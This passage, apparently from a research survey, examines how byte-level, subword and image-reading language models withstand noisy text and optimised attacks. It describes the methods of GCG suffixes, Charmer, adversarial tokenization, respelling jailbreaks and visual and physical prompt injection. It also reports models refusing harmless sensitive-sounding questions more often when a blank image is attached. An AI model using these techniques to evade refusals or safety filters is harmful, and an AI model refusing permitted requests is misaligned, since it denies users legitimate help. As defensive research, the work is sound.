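Yes-or-no boundary choices are difficult to train because a tiny change in the weights usually changes none of them. H-Net therefore blends the main network's output for each chunk with a running average of earlier chunks. A chunk with boundary score P contributes a share P of its own output, and the running average supplies the rest. At a score of 0.5, half of the result comes from earlier chunks, so an uncertain boundary does less damage. A penalty during training keeps the average chunk near a chosen length.

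The two-stage version of H-Net groups bytes into small chunks, then groups those into larger ones. On ordinary English, H-Net learned to cut mostly near spaces. When Hwang and colleagues deleted the spaces from a passage, the model still often cut between the words.

### The same five kinds of noise

Both groups tested their models on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings for a short passage. They altered the text in five ways: putting it in capitals with a space after every letter, deleting 10% of the characters, capitalising letters at random, repeating some characters up to four times, and putting everything in capitals.

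The first three models in the table have 8 billion parameters each. BLT and the Llama 3 model had the same training data, while Meta's Llama 3.1 had about 16 times as much. The last two columns compare an H-Net of 1.6 billion parameters with a token-based model of 1.3 billion. Both were trained on the same text with the same amount of computation. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| HellaSwag text | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | BLT | Token-based model | Two-stage H-Net |
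|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| Spaced capitals | 45.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 | 31.6 | 31.1 |
| Deleted characters | 53.8 | 57.3 | 58.2 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.0 | 65.7 | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| Repeated characters | 57.0 | 61.5 | 66.6 | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 76.5 | 77.3 | 43.0 | 61.7 |
| Average of the five | 56.9 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 32.3 | 40.9 |

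(Pagnoni and colleagues give BLT's average as 64.3, but its five scores average 65.1.)

With the same training data, BLT beat the token-based Llama 3 on every kind of noise, by about 8 percentage points on average. Training on more text brought another token-based model, Llama 3.1, within a point of BLT's average, and it did better than BLT on spaced capitals. But on CUTE, a test of tasks such as spelling a word or swapping two letters, Llama 3.1 scored 20.0%, compared with 27.5% for Llama 3 and 54.1% for BLT. Some of BLT's lead on CUTE may come from the prompts, which the researchers did not adapt to the token-based models. Even so, a model can evidently learn to read damaged text without becoming good at manipulating letters.

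H-Net's advantage over its token-based counterpart was also large, but about four-fifths of it came from the two tests that only changed capitals. All-capital text barely affected H-Net, whereas the token-based model lost 15 points. A developer could remove this weakness much more simply by converting all text to lower case before tokenizing, although the model could then no longer distinguish "US" from "us". H-Net did no better than the token-based model on capital letters separated by spaces, and both scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

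Because guessing alone would give 25% accuracy, Hwang and colleagues also calculate a robustness score, 100 × (altered accuracy − 0.25) / (clean accuracy − 0.25), with accuracies written as fractions. The score is the percentage of a model's advantage over guessing that remains when the text is altered. The two-stage H-Net scored 42.8 and the token-based model scored 22.2. Applying the formula to the larger models gives about 72 for BLT, 71 for Llama 3.1 and 59 for Llama 3.

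This score can still make a weak model look robust. In a smaller version of the experiment, a standard transformer that read single bytes without grouping them scored 36.6, compared with 20.2 for a token-based model. Yet their average accuracies on damaged text were almost identical, at 31.0% and 30.9%. The byte-level model scored higher only because it was less accurate on clean text, at 41.5% against 54.5%. Replacing tokens with bytes therefore produced no usable gain on its own. The gain appeared only in architectures that grouped the bytes and also performed well on clean text.

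How the models grouped bytes mattered less. Among the larger models, an H-Net that cut text at spaces by a fixed rule averaged 39.8% on damaged text, compared with 38.6% for a one-stage H-Net that learned its boundaries and 40.9% for the two-stage version. Among the smaller models, even a version that grouped every six bytes averaged 36.1%, close to the 36.8% of the version that cut at spaces.

In these tests, fixed groups did about as well as groups cut at spaces, even though missing or repeated characters should affect fixed groups most, since each one shifts the contents of every later group. Both scored 31.2% on deleted characters. One likely reason for the similar results is that H-Net processes the bytes in context before grouping them, so a group's vector already contains information about its neighbours. But these scores are so close to guessing that the test could easily miss a real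 difference.

BLT's advantage on HellaSwag did not extend to the broader set of questions used by Altıntaş and colleagues. A BLT with 1 billion parameters had an average drop of 0.21, tied with Meta's Llama-3.2-1B for the largest among the twenty outside models, whose mean drop was 0.16. It was average on English noise but worse than average on noise in other languages and on styled Unicode. BLT's training data differed from the other models', so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of patches. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that a model that learns where to group bytes may, like a tokenizer, have trouble with damaged text that was rare in its training data.

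### Turning token models into byte models

Training a large byte-level model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so some researchers convert existing token-based models instead. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) do this with an architecture based on H-Net. They copy the weights of a token-based "teacher" into the main network of a byte-level "student", then train the student in stages.

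First, the student's encoder learns to turn the bytes of each token into the vector that the teacher uses for that token. For N tokens, this step minimises (1/N) Σ‖e_k − ê_k‖², where e_k is the teacher's vector and ê_k the student's. Next, the student learns to match the teacher's predictions while using the teacher's token boundaries. The router then learns to predict those boundaries from the bytes. Finally, the researchers replace the output layer and train the whole model to predict bytes.

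The conversion used about 125 billion bytes of training text. Across eight standard benchmarks, the students scored below their teachers by an average of 2.9 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B and 2.2 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell from 56.0% to 51.8% for Llama and from 73.0% to 68.5% for Qwen.

These benchmarks use clean text, so they don't test whether such a student gains a byte-level model's tolerance of typos. There is reason to doubt that it would from the conversion alone, because its main network starts with the teacher's weights and its router learns to copy the tokenizer. When the training text contains a misspelling, the early stages reward the student for splitting it into the same fragments as the tokenizer and for matching the teacher's predictions from them. The final stage removes these rewards and might undo some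 of their effect. In the terms used earlier, the conversion changes φ but deliberately keeps g as close as possible to the original.

Altıntaş and colleagues also tested two other converted models under noise, Bolmo-1B and Bolmo-7B, which are byte-level models that their developers made from the open OLMo models by a related method. On English noise, Bolmo-1B had a drop of 0.23, compared with 0.11 for Bolmo-7B and at most 0.19 for the fourteen controlled models. Bolmo-1B also answered only 65% of clean English questions correctly, compared with 90% for Bolmo-7B. The study did not compare the Bolmo models with the OLMo models they came from, so it can't show what the conversion itself changed.

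The 2017 translation experiments suggest that a converted model might benefit from some training on misspelled text, perhaps more than from the change to bytes. A fair test would give the token-based teacher the same extra training, because otherwise any improvement might come entirely from that training rather than from the new representation.

### Reading text as an image

Models that read rendered text should do best against lookalike letters, which barely change the image. Rust and colleagues found that PIXEL resisted such substitutions better than BERT, although BERT was somewhat stronger on ordinary English. The same pattern holds for MIXAR, a more recent model that reads rendered text in several languages. With 10% of characters replaced by lookalikes, MIXAR keeps 54 to 83% of its accuracy on clean text, compared with 26 to 56% for models with tokenizers.

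This is good evidence that rendering narrows the class, but MIXAR still loses between about a sixth and almost half of its accuracy. Letters that people readily accept as substitutes often differ slightly from the originals, and even a small hook or accent changes some pixels. The model has to learn that these slightly different shapes mean the same thing, because rendering doesn't map each lookalike to one standard letter as a lookup table would.

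Rendering text as images helps less against ordinary misspellings. A missing letter shifts the rest of the line to the left, so the squares PIXEL cuts the line into contain different parts of the letters that follow. Drawing each word as a separate image would confine the shift to that word, but deleting a space or adding one inside a word would still change the images completely.

### Random noise described as adversarial

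Hwang and colleagues call the damaged HellaSwag passages "adversarial text inputs", and work on rendered text often calls random letter substitutions "orthographic attacks". These terms describe the kind of change, since an attacker could delete letters or use lookalikes, but not how the characters were chosen. The HellaSwag tests picked characters at random and did not use a model's answers to find more damaging choices. There are about 10²⁷ ways to delete 20 characters from a passage of 200, and a random test tries only one or a few of them.

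Testing with random noise gives a reasonable estimate of the threat from an attacker who alters thousands of messages automatically and never learns which ones got through, because that attacker's success rate is the model's average failure rate. The estimate is too low when the attacker can see the results and try again. If each random version of a message had an independent 2% chance of causing an error, an attacker who could test 100 versions would have an 87% chance of finding one that worked, even without knowing anything about the model.

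## Optimised attacks on subword, character and byte models

An attacker who has a model's weights can use the gradient to find typos that are likely to do damage, rather than trying them at random. With images, the attacker can nudge each pixel in the direction the gradient indicates. There is no character halfway between an "e" and an "a", so attackers on text use the gradient to choose among whole replacements.

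### Gradients over letters and tokens

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a news classifier that takes single characters as input. Each character enters the model as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from slot a to slot b. If J is the model's error and xᵢ is the row for the i-th character, the estimated change in error is

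∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾,

which is the slope at the new slot minus the slope at the old one. Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives this estimate for every possible replacement. Testing each replacement directly would take more than 16,000 runs for an article of 240 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols. HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as series of replacements, and it keeps the ten most promising sets of changes at each step.

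By changing up to 10% of an article's characters, the attack made the classifier at least 90% confident in the wrong topic on more than 90% of articles. The changes lowered human accuracy on the same task by less than 2 percentage points. Adversarial training with HotFlip's own replacements lowered the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, but training with replacements found without gradients lowered it only to 95.6%.

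Character input gave little protection against an attacker who could choose the characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a character-level model computes a vector for any string, including nonsense, and that one wrong letter can move a word's vector close to that of a different word. When they changed "local" to "loral", the word with the nearest vector was "moral".

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same kind of estimate to a language model's tokens. The attacker adds a suffix of arbitrary tokens to a request that the model would refuse, and chooses an opening that a compliant answer might have. The attacker then searches for a suffix that minimises −log p(opening | request, suffix), so that the model becomes likely to start complying. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) describes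 how GCG takes the gradient with respect to the row of zeros and a single 1 that represents each current token. The attacker uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. The model runs are necessary because swapping one token for an unrelated one is a large change, and the gradient predicts the effects of large changes poorly.

The attack depends on searching for an effective suffix. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) added a random, unoptimised suffix to each prompt and found that such suffixes could not account for the success of its GCG variant.

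GCG does not require subwords. A byte-level model would offer 256 candidates at each position instead of the roughly 128,000 in Llama 3's vocabulary, although each replacement would change less text. If a service accepts only text, a subword tokenizer may split the attacker's suffix differently from the way the attacker planned. A byte-level model would remove this obstacle, because bytes that form valid text always reach it unchanged.

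### Spelling attacks on subword models

Attackers can't compute a gradient for a single letter in a model with a subword tokenizer, because letters don't reach the model separately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) worked around this in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*. They split an important word into at least three pieces, keep the first and last, and use gradients to search for replacements for the middle. The search favours pieces that have the same length as the original and look similar to it.

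*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, an attack that needs only the model's scores, not its gradients. Charmer places a space at each position in turn to find the 20 positions where a change does the most damage. It then tries deletion and every available character at those positions, and keeps the most harmful edit. It repeats this up to 10 times, or 20 for news articles. For Llama 2, the researchers used a faster version that searches fewer positions. The table gives the success rate in per cent, with the average number of edited characters in brackets.

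| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (AG-News) | 98.5 (3.68) | 96.9 (3.73) | not tested |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 100 (1.14) | 100 (1.17) | not tested |
| The same, on a smaller dataset (RTE) | 97.0 (1.55) | 97.2 (1.61) | 97.1 (1.68) |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 97.7 (1.94) | 97.9 (2.20) | 93.5 (2.40) |
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 100 (1.47) | 99.5 (1.76) | 95.5 (2.55) |

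Against BERT on news articles, the gradient attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded 86.7% of the time and needed 15.7 edits on average. Charmer succeeded more often, with about a quarter of the edits and a twentieth of the computing time. Hiding the gradient for each letter therefore obstructed one method of attack without making the model robust, much as thermometer coding did for pixels.

Charmer also shows how much a robustness guarantee depends on the class of attacks it covers. Jones and colleagues designed their robust encoding for an attacker who edits only the interior of words. When Charmer followed their rules on film reviews, it succeeded against the encoding 0.96% of the time, compared with 96.65% against undefended BERT. With one rule relaxed at a time, success against the encoding rose to 88.9% when Charmer could change a word's first letter, and to 98.1% when it could instead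 use characters other than lowercase English letters. A space, for instance, can split a word into two strings that belong to different clusters.

Adversarial training had similarly narrow effects. Training BERT on Charmer's edits reduced the success rate of one-character attacks from 64.0% to 20.3%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.4% to 87.2%. The success rate of an attack that replaces whole words stayed at 95%. Training on word replacements reduced that rate to 71.4%, but it did not help against character edits and lowered ordinary accuracy more than training on Charmer's edits did.

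### Weaknesses that come with a vocabulary

Some attacks are possible only because the model has a vocabulary of subword tokens. The search in *Adversarial Tokenization* leaves every letter of a request unchanged and alters only how the text is split into tokens. It starts with one split, evaluates every small change to it, and picks the one that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by complying. It then repeats from the new split.

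The paper reports StrongREJECT scores for three open models, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. The scores run from 0 to 1, and a high score means the model gave a relevant answer to a harmful request instead of refusing. The table shows average scores on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Model | Usual cuts | GCG suffix | Adversarial cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.275 |
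| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.170 | 0.150 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.214 |

The same cuts also affected separate models that screen for harmful requests. LlamaGuard, which shares Llama 3's tokenizer, missed 3.3% of the AdvBench requests with the usual cuts and 16.2% with the adversarial ones, even though the search had not targeted it.

An attacker needs the model's probabilities to run the search and must be able to submit token IDs directly to use the result. People who run an open model can do both. A service that accepts token IDs can still block the attack by turning them back into text and tokenizing it again. According to the paper, this can lose information because two token IDs sometimes stand for the same string. Gemma 2 has 8,381 such pairs.

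Open models have to be defended through training. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model of about a billion parameters on questions about the letters inside words, then searched for ways of splitting the input into tokens that would make it choose a wrong answer. After standard fine-tuning, this attack reduced accuracy from 94% to 6.1%, while random splits reduced it by only 29.8 points. When the researchers split the training text in a different random way each time, accuracy under attack was 69.6%, and accuracy on ordinary input barely changed.

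The method for choosing the random cuts mattered. An existing method, StochasTok, repeatedly splits a token into two valid tokens. If a vocabulary contains "revolution", "re", "vol" and "ution", but neither "revol" nor "volution", StochasTok can never produce "re", "vol", "ution", because either possible first split needs a missing token. An attacker could therefore use cuts that were absent from the model's training data. The most successful method in the study, Uniform-K, instead draws with equal probability from all the ways of cutting the text with a given number of extra splits.

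Steger and colleagues found the same pattern with a small Qwen model and on a second test of spelling skills. But they did not test refusals, and their attack examines only small changes at each step, so a more thorough search might lower the 69.6%. Putting ten randomly cut examples in the prompt, without retraining the model, gave only mild protection.

A vocabulary can also contain "glitch" tokens, which almost never appeared in the model's training text. This can happen when developers build the tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another. A username that appears thousands of times in the tokenizer's text can get its own token but be almost absent from the model's text. The token's vector then stays close to its random starting value, and a prompt that contains the token can produce erratic output.

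BPE creates some rare tokens even when both bodies of text match. To build "penguin", for example, it might first create "pengui", which then has almost no use but may appear when someone misspells the word. *LiteToken* (2026) removes such leftover tokens from the vocabulary, which made models more robust to misspelled and noisy text, often without further training. This is unusually direct evidence about the encoder, because φ changed while g stayed nearly the same, but it concerns noise rather than optimised attacks.

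A byte-level BPE tokenizer can also produce incomplete tokens, which contain only part of a character or join the last byte of one character to the first byte of the next. Such a token is ill-formed UTF-8 on its own, and the model learns to interpret it mainly beside the few tokens that usually complete it. An attacker can write valid text that places it beside a token it rarely appears with. An attacker who can submit token IDs can also leave the character unfinished, creating an input that no valid text would produce.

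A pure byte model, which processes single bytes without a learned vocabulary, lacks most of these weaknesses. Each string has exactly one byte sequence, so an attacker cannot split it differently, and there are no leftover merges or tokens that straddle two characters. The model can still receive ill-formed UTF-8 if a service accepts raw bytes. Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, so a model trained only on valid text gets no examples of them. A service can prevent both problems by checking that the input is valid UTF-8.

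Switching to bytes prevents attacks that use alternative tokenizations of the same text, but so does a subword service that accepts only text. Bytes add the most protection for open models, where the attacker controls every step before the learned layers.

### Do fragmented words escape safety training?

A subword tokenizer usually splits a misspelled word into fragments. Some researchers argue that this lets misspelled requests get past refusals, because safety training uses correctly spelled words and the fragments don't activate what the model learned from those words. On this view, the tokenizer causes the mismatched generalisation.

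In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025, revised April 2026), Aswal and Jaiswal tested 460 harmful requests phrased as hypothetical scenarios. They rewrote each one in a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters, then respelled the sensitive words by sound, as some people write "dezain" for "design". The table shows the attack success rate in per cent. The last column covers the respelled requests and gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, that addressed the request.

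| Model | English | Mixed | Mixed and respelled | Relevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 24 | 50 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6 | 34 | 63 | 95 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24 | 65 | 55 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 74 | 68 | 74 |

Mixing the languages raised the success rate by 28 points in Llama and 41 in Gemma. Respelling the mixed-language requests then raised it by 26 points in GPT-4o-mini and 29 in Llama, but lowered it slightly in the other two models, which also understood the respelled requests less well. When the researchers added standard jailbreak templates, respelling made almost no difference in any model.

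Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that tokenization is the root cause of the attack's success, partly because word fragments contributed less to Llama's refusals than intact words did. But they measured this only on requests where respelling had worked and mixing Hindi and English alone mostly hadn't. Their main example also replaces one of the sensitive words with a Hindi equivalent, so fragmentation is not the only change.

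Another of their experiments suggests that the weakness lies in the model's later layers rather than its tokenizer. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful English prompts from harmless ones using Llama's internal activations, then tested them on respelled prompts. Accuracy was about 50% at the input, no better than guessing, rose to about 99% in layers 7 to 17, and fell back to about 50% in the last layers. The model had evidently recovered the meaning from the fragments, but its later layers no longer represented harmfulness as they did for the English prompts.

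The researchers then froze the layers up to layer 17 and trained the rest to respond to respelled prompts as they did to the English versions. On 521 automatically generated prompts, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 22%. So even if fragmentation starts the problem, a developer can repair much of it without changing the tokenizer.

In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Liu and Wu (2026) tested the fragmentation account on five open models. They optimised character changes to break up safety-related words. For 80 to 100% of the requests that a model had refused, the first token of its reply no longer signalled a refusal. Only 48% of these changes led to harmful answers, so measuring the first token alone would overstate the danger by about a factor of two. The disruption appeared in roughly the last 30% of the layers, broadly where Aswal and Jaiswal had found it. A scan of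 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets found no deliberately fragmented prompts.

Adding the missing examples did not reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on fragmented prompts, and in three of the five families the attack stopped working, but these models also refused more harmless requests. They also tried DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. In the three families where they could rule out training-set size as a confound, no version protected consistently across repeated runs. The gap in safety training may be part of the cause, but a modest amount of fine-tuning to fill it did not restore the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

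Misspelling a word also changes how it is split into tokens, so neither study can fully separate the two effects. *Adversarial Tokenization* comes closer because it changes the split without changing the spelling. In one test with a single harmful request, even random splits that differed enough from the usual one made the three models more likely to comply. Changing the tokenization alone can therefore weaken refusals, but this doesn't show that it explains most of the effect of misspellings.

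*TokenBreak* (2025) also links vulnerability to the tokenizer. The attack adds one letter to the front of selected words, which makes some text classifiers miss harmful content that the intended recipient still understands. Other tokenization strategies mitigate the attack, but each pretrained model works only with its own tokenizer, so changing the tokenizer in practice means changing the model.

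A misspelling wouldn't change how a pure byte model splits a word, since the model reads every word as single bytes. But if its developers used the same safety data, it would also have seen few misspelled requests during safety training. Whether it would refuse them more reliably depends on how well its later layers connect the two spellings, which the number of bytes doesn't determine.

### The missing comparison

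A search found no studies that ran optimised attacks on matched byte-level and subword language models. Such a study would be the most direct test of whether replacing tokens with bytes makes spelling attacks harder. Older studies of smaller models are only a partial substitute, and their results disagree.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, compared film-review classifiers that took whole words, characters, both together, or word pieces as input. Their attacker tried every permitted edit inside the longer words of a sentence. Two edits per sentence were enough to reduce a classifier to guessing. The character and word-piece models were more vulnerable than the word-level model, even though they can use the rest of a misspelled word.

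Pruthi and colleagues explain this by counting the distinct inputs an attacker can produce. A word-level model maps almost every misspelling of "penguin" to the same "unknown" marker, so an attacker can do little more than erase the word. A character model receives a different input for each misspelling, which gives the attacker many more chances to find a harmful one. Pruthi and colleagues call the share of edits that produce distinct inputs the system's sensitivity. By this measure, bytes have no advantage over a subword tokenizer that preserves all the text, because every edit produces a new input in both. Any advantage would have to come from each edit having a smaller effect on average.

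The comparison was not matched, however, because the word-piece classifier was BERT and the other three were much smaller networks of a different design. *Char2Subword* (2020) made a closer comparison by keeping mBERT but computing the vectors for its word pieces from their characters. An attack on the most important words reduced the modified model's accuracy at judging the sentiment of mixed Spanish and English text from 57.7% to 45.3%, and the original mBERT's from 56.1% to 39.3%.

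Character information apparently helped, but the test used DeepWordBug, a weak attack. In the comparison by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, DeepWordBug succeeded against BERT on 60.5% of news articles, while Charmer succeeded on 98.5%. Charmer might have found enough errors in both versions of mBERT to eliminate the difference between them.

Byte-level models that group their bytes have been more robust to random noise than matched subword models, but HotFlip's results on characters give reason to doubt that this advantage would survive an optimised attack. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same text until they reached similar accuracy on unaltered questions, then allow the attacker the same number of character edits and the same computing time against each. Charmer could attack both without modification, since it needs only the model's scores. A gradient attack would need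 adapting to each model, and if the model learns where to group bytes, the attack would also have to account for edits that move the group boundaries.

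## Image and audio inputs as new routes into language models

Adding an image encoder to a language model exposes it to two new classes of attack from anyone who can submit pictures. The attacker can use gradients to find small pixel changes that disrupt the model, or write instructions in the picture as readable text. Only the second attack requires a model that can read text in images.

### Pixel patterns found by gradient

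In 2023, optimised images defeated safety training much more easily than optimised text did. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first tried to make language models produce toxic words by optimising up to 30 tokens of text. The better of two existing attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, which had no safety training, but only 8% of the time against Vicuna, an open chatbot which had some.

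To check whether this meant that Vicuna's training worked, Carlini and colleagues built test cases in which they knew a successful input existed, because brute force could find it. The text attacks still missed it, so their failure was not evidence of safety. By contrast, changing pixels easily made open vision-language models produce harmful output. The researchers conjectured that better text attacks would do the same, and GCG, which appeared later that year, did.

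Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, found that one picture could make a model comply with many harmful requests. They collected 66 derogatory sentences y₁, …, y₆₆ and searched for the picture x′ that made the model most likely to write them, by minimising −Σ log p(yᵢ | x′). They then paired the picture with other harmful requests. A photograph of a panda, altered by at most 16/255 per pixel, made the model comply with requests about violent crime, which the search had not targeted. The method worked on three vision-language models. Pictures built for one also had some effect on the others, although later attempts to transfer image jailbreaks have often failed.

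MiniGPT-4, one of the three, turns a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 32 vectors, which enter the language model in the same way as the vectors of 32 tokens. Qi and colleagues count about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible pictures of that size, compared with 10¹²⁸ possible texts of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The larger space contains more successful attacks, but that alone wouldn't make them easy to find. They are easier to find in pictures partly because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, and the gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change much better than the effect of a token swap. A picture can also produce vectors that match no token, while a text attacker is restricted to the vectors in the vocabulary table. Over the same number of steps, the text attack that Qi and colleagues ran for comparison took about 12 times as much computation as the picture attack.

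An attacker may not need access to the language model to make an adversarial image. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) made harmless-looking images with access only to the vision encoder, by steering the encoder's output towards chosen embeddings. Many VLMs reuse a public encoder such as CLIP, so an attacker can often make these images without the company's own weights.

### Words inside the picture

An attacker can put words in a picture without computing gradients. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) compared this method with pixel patterns on 500 photographs of cats and dogs. Llava-Next-72B, an open VLM, had to choose each animal's breed from four options, and it was right 91% of the time without an attack. The attacker tried to make it name a particular wrong breed. The text attack found an area of even colour and shifted the pixels under each letter by the maximum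 allowed amount. When that maximum is 8/255, people can hardly see the words. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer, in per cent.

| Largest change per pixel | Faint text | Best transferred pixel pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.6 | 7.8 |
| 16/255 | 65.4 | 11.8 |
| 32/255 | 76.6 | 12.6 |

The comparison favours text because Zhu didn't build the pixel patterns on the full 72-billion-parameter model. Computing gradients on it took too much computing power, so Zhu used a smaller model or the vision encoder that the two models share. A white-box attack on the full model might have done much better. The result is still relevant to attackers with little computing power, and it shows that readable text can fit within a limit on pixel changes.

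Only the more capable models followed the written instructions. In a preliminary test with clearly visible text, models of 3 to 32 billion parameters could transcribe the words but did not obey them. Llava-Next-72B obeyed a simple instruction, and only OpenAI's GPT-4 models obeyed an instruction to describe a tiger as a cat. As with Base64, models became vulnerable once they could process the input.

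The attacker doesn't need access to the image file either. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker places printed text where a camera will see it, without knowing what the user will ask. Across ten vision–language models, the attack succeeded 70 to 98% of the time in simulated environments. On a real vehicle with a camera, it succeeded more than 80% of the time despite changes in distance and lighting. Web agents that read screenshots face the same kind of prompt injection.

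### The same prompts as text and as images

Presenting a harmful prompt as an image can also make it less effective. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) took 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, which includes harmful requests already altered by known jailbreak methods. They sent each prompt to four VLMs as text and as images of black letters on a white background, in twelve sizes. A short, neutral instruction to follow the image accompanied each one. They turned off the guardrails around the three commercial models. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

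| Model | Text | Image, most effective letter size | Image, 6-pixel letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 21.6 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0 | 75.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9 | 48.2 | 23.9 |

Rendering the prompts as images reduced their success rate by almost four-fifths on GPT-4o and by more than half on Claude, but made almost no difference on Qwen3-VL. The effect also depended on how the prompt was made. TAP uses a language model to rewrite the request in ordinary prose, and GPTFuzz automatically varies known jailbreak templates. The next table gives the success rate as text, then as an image with 20-pixel letters.

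| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude | Mistral | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 76.4 → 4.9 | 59.4 → 11.4 | 95.6 → 74.7 | 71.6 → 72.9 |
| TAP | 71.2 → 38.4 | 51.2 → 19.2 | 84.0 → 80.0 | 58.4 → 56.8 |
| GPTFuzz | 50.0 → 0.0 | 24.2 → 12.9 | 67.7 → 58.1 | 33.9 → 38.7 |
| Other jailbreak prompts | 10.1 → 2.2 | 42.8 → 21.0 | 82.8 → 73.7 | 39.3 → 37.5 |

GCG optimises a suffix as a specific token sequence. A picture of the suffix produces different vectors, and the model may also misread its odd characters, so a large drop in its effect is plausible. Prose written by TAP keeps its meaning when rendered as a picture, and it kept over half its effect on GPT-4o. This doesn't explain the Qwen3-VL result, where the suffix prompts worked just as well when rendered as pictures. Perhaps that model would have answered many of the requests without any suffix, but the comparison didn't test this.

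All the prompts were designed as text, so the study tested old attacks on a new representation. Those attacks became weaker on two of the models and somewhat weaker on a third. An attacker who knew that a service accepted pictures could optimise the pixels instead, and the study's results don't show how GPT-4o would have fared against such an attack.

The text prompts also came without a picture, so the comparison changed both the form of the words and whether an image was attached. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, separated these effects by sending identical text with and without a blank white picture. For harmless questions that sound sensitive, such as those about privacy or self-harm, the blank picture raised refusals from 12% to 63% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% on GPT-4o-mini and from 11% to 34% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Refusals hardly changed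 on a fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On plainly neutral requests, only Flash-Lite refused noticeably more often with the picture.

In the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, adding a large blank picture to the prompt raised refusals from 54% to 86%. Padding the prompt with the same number of text tokens instead left refusals at 54%, so longer input didn't cause the rise, at least in this model. Telling the hosted models to ignore the picture removed only a small part of its effect.

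Across the models tested, the blank picture also reduced success on harmful requests by 5 to 18 percentage points. Some of the apparent protection on GPT-4o and Claude may therefore come from the presence of an image rather than the rendering of the words. The two studies used different versions of these models, so we can't simply subtract one effect from the other. Balakrishnan and colleagues also sent no harmless prompts, so they couldn't detect a rise in unnecessary refusals. Adding a blank picture to each text prompt and including harmless prompts would address both problems.

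### Why earlier studies found the opposite

Earlier work had found that pictures made jailbreaks more effective. According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, the FigStep attack, which draws harmful requests as images, succeeded 82.5% of the time across six open VLMs, and success rose from 5% to 77% on the benchmark MM-SafetyBench. The choice of prompts explains part of the contrast. If requests succeed only 5% of the time as text, their success rate can rise much more than it can fall. The SALAD-Bench prompts had already gone through jailbreak methods designed for text, so their success rate could fall further.

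Safety training and legibility probably explain much of the rest. A request in a picture succeeds only if the model reads it and then complies, so its success rate is

P(success) = P(reads) × P(complies | reads).

An older model might read the words in a picture but fail to connect them with the requests it learned to refuse in text, so pictures would be an effective way to get harmful requests past it. A model that makes this connection refuses the drawn request too. A model that can't read the words gives no harmful answer, but this protection lasts only until it can read them.

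Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, found evidence of this connection in ten open VLMs. They paired harmful pictures with the same neutral question, so that any reason to refuse came from the picture. Every model refused more often when the picture contained harmful text than when it showed a harmful scene, so refusal depended heavily on words the model could read. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89.2% of the time when the picture contained harmful text and 57.8% of the time when it showed a harmful scene.

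Li and colleagues then searched the models for neurons (single numbers in a layer's activations) that cause refusals. They replaced each candidate's value with its average on safe requests and measured how much less likely the model became to begin with a refusal. Because other neurons can compensate for a disabled one, they repeated the search after disabling the ones already found. On average, 88 neurons per model, fewer than one in 10,000, had a clear effect on refusals of harmful text. Disabling them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling them had no consistent effect.

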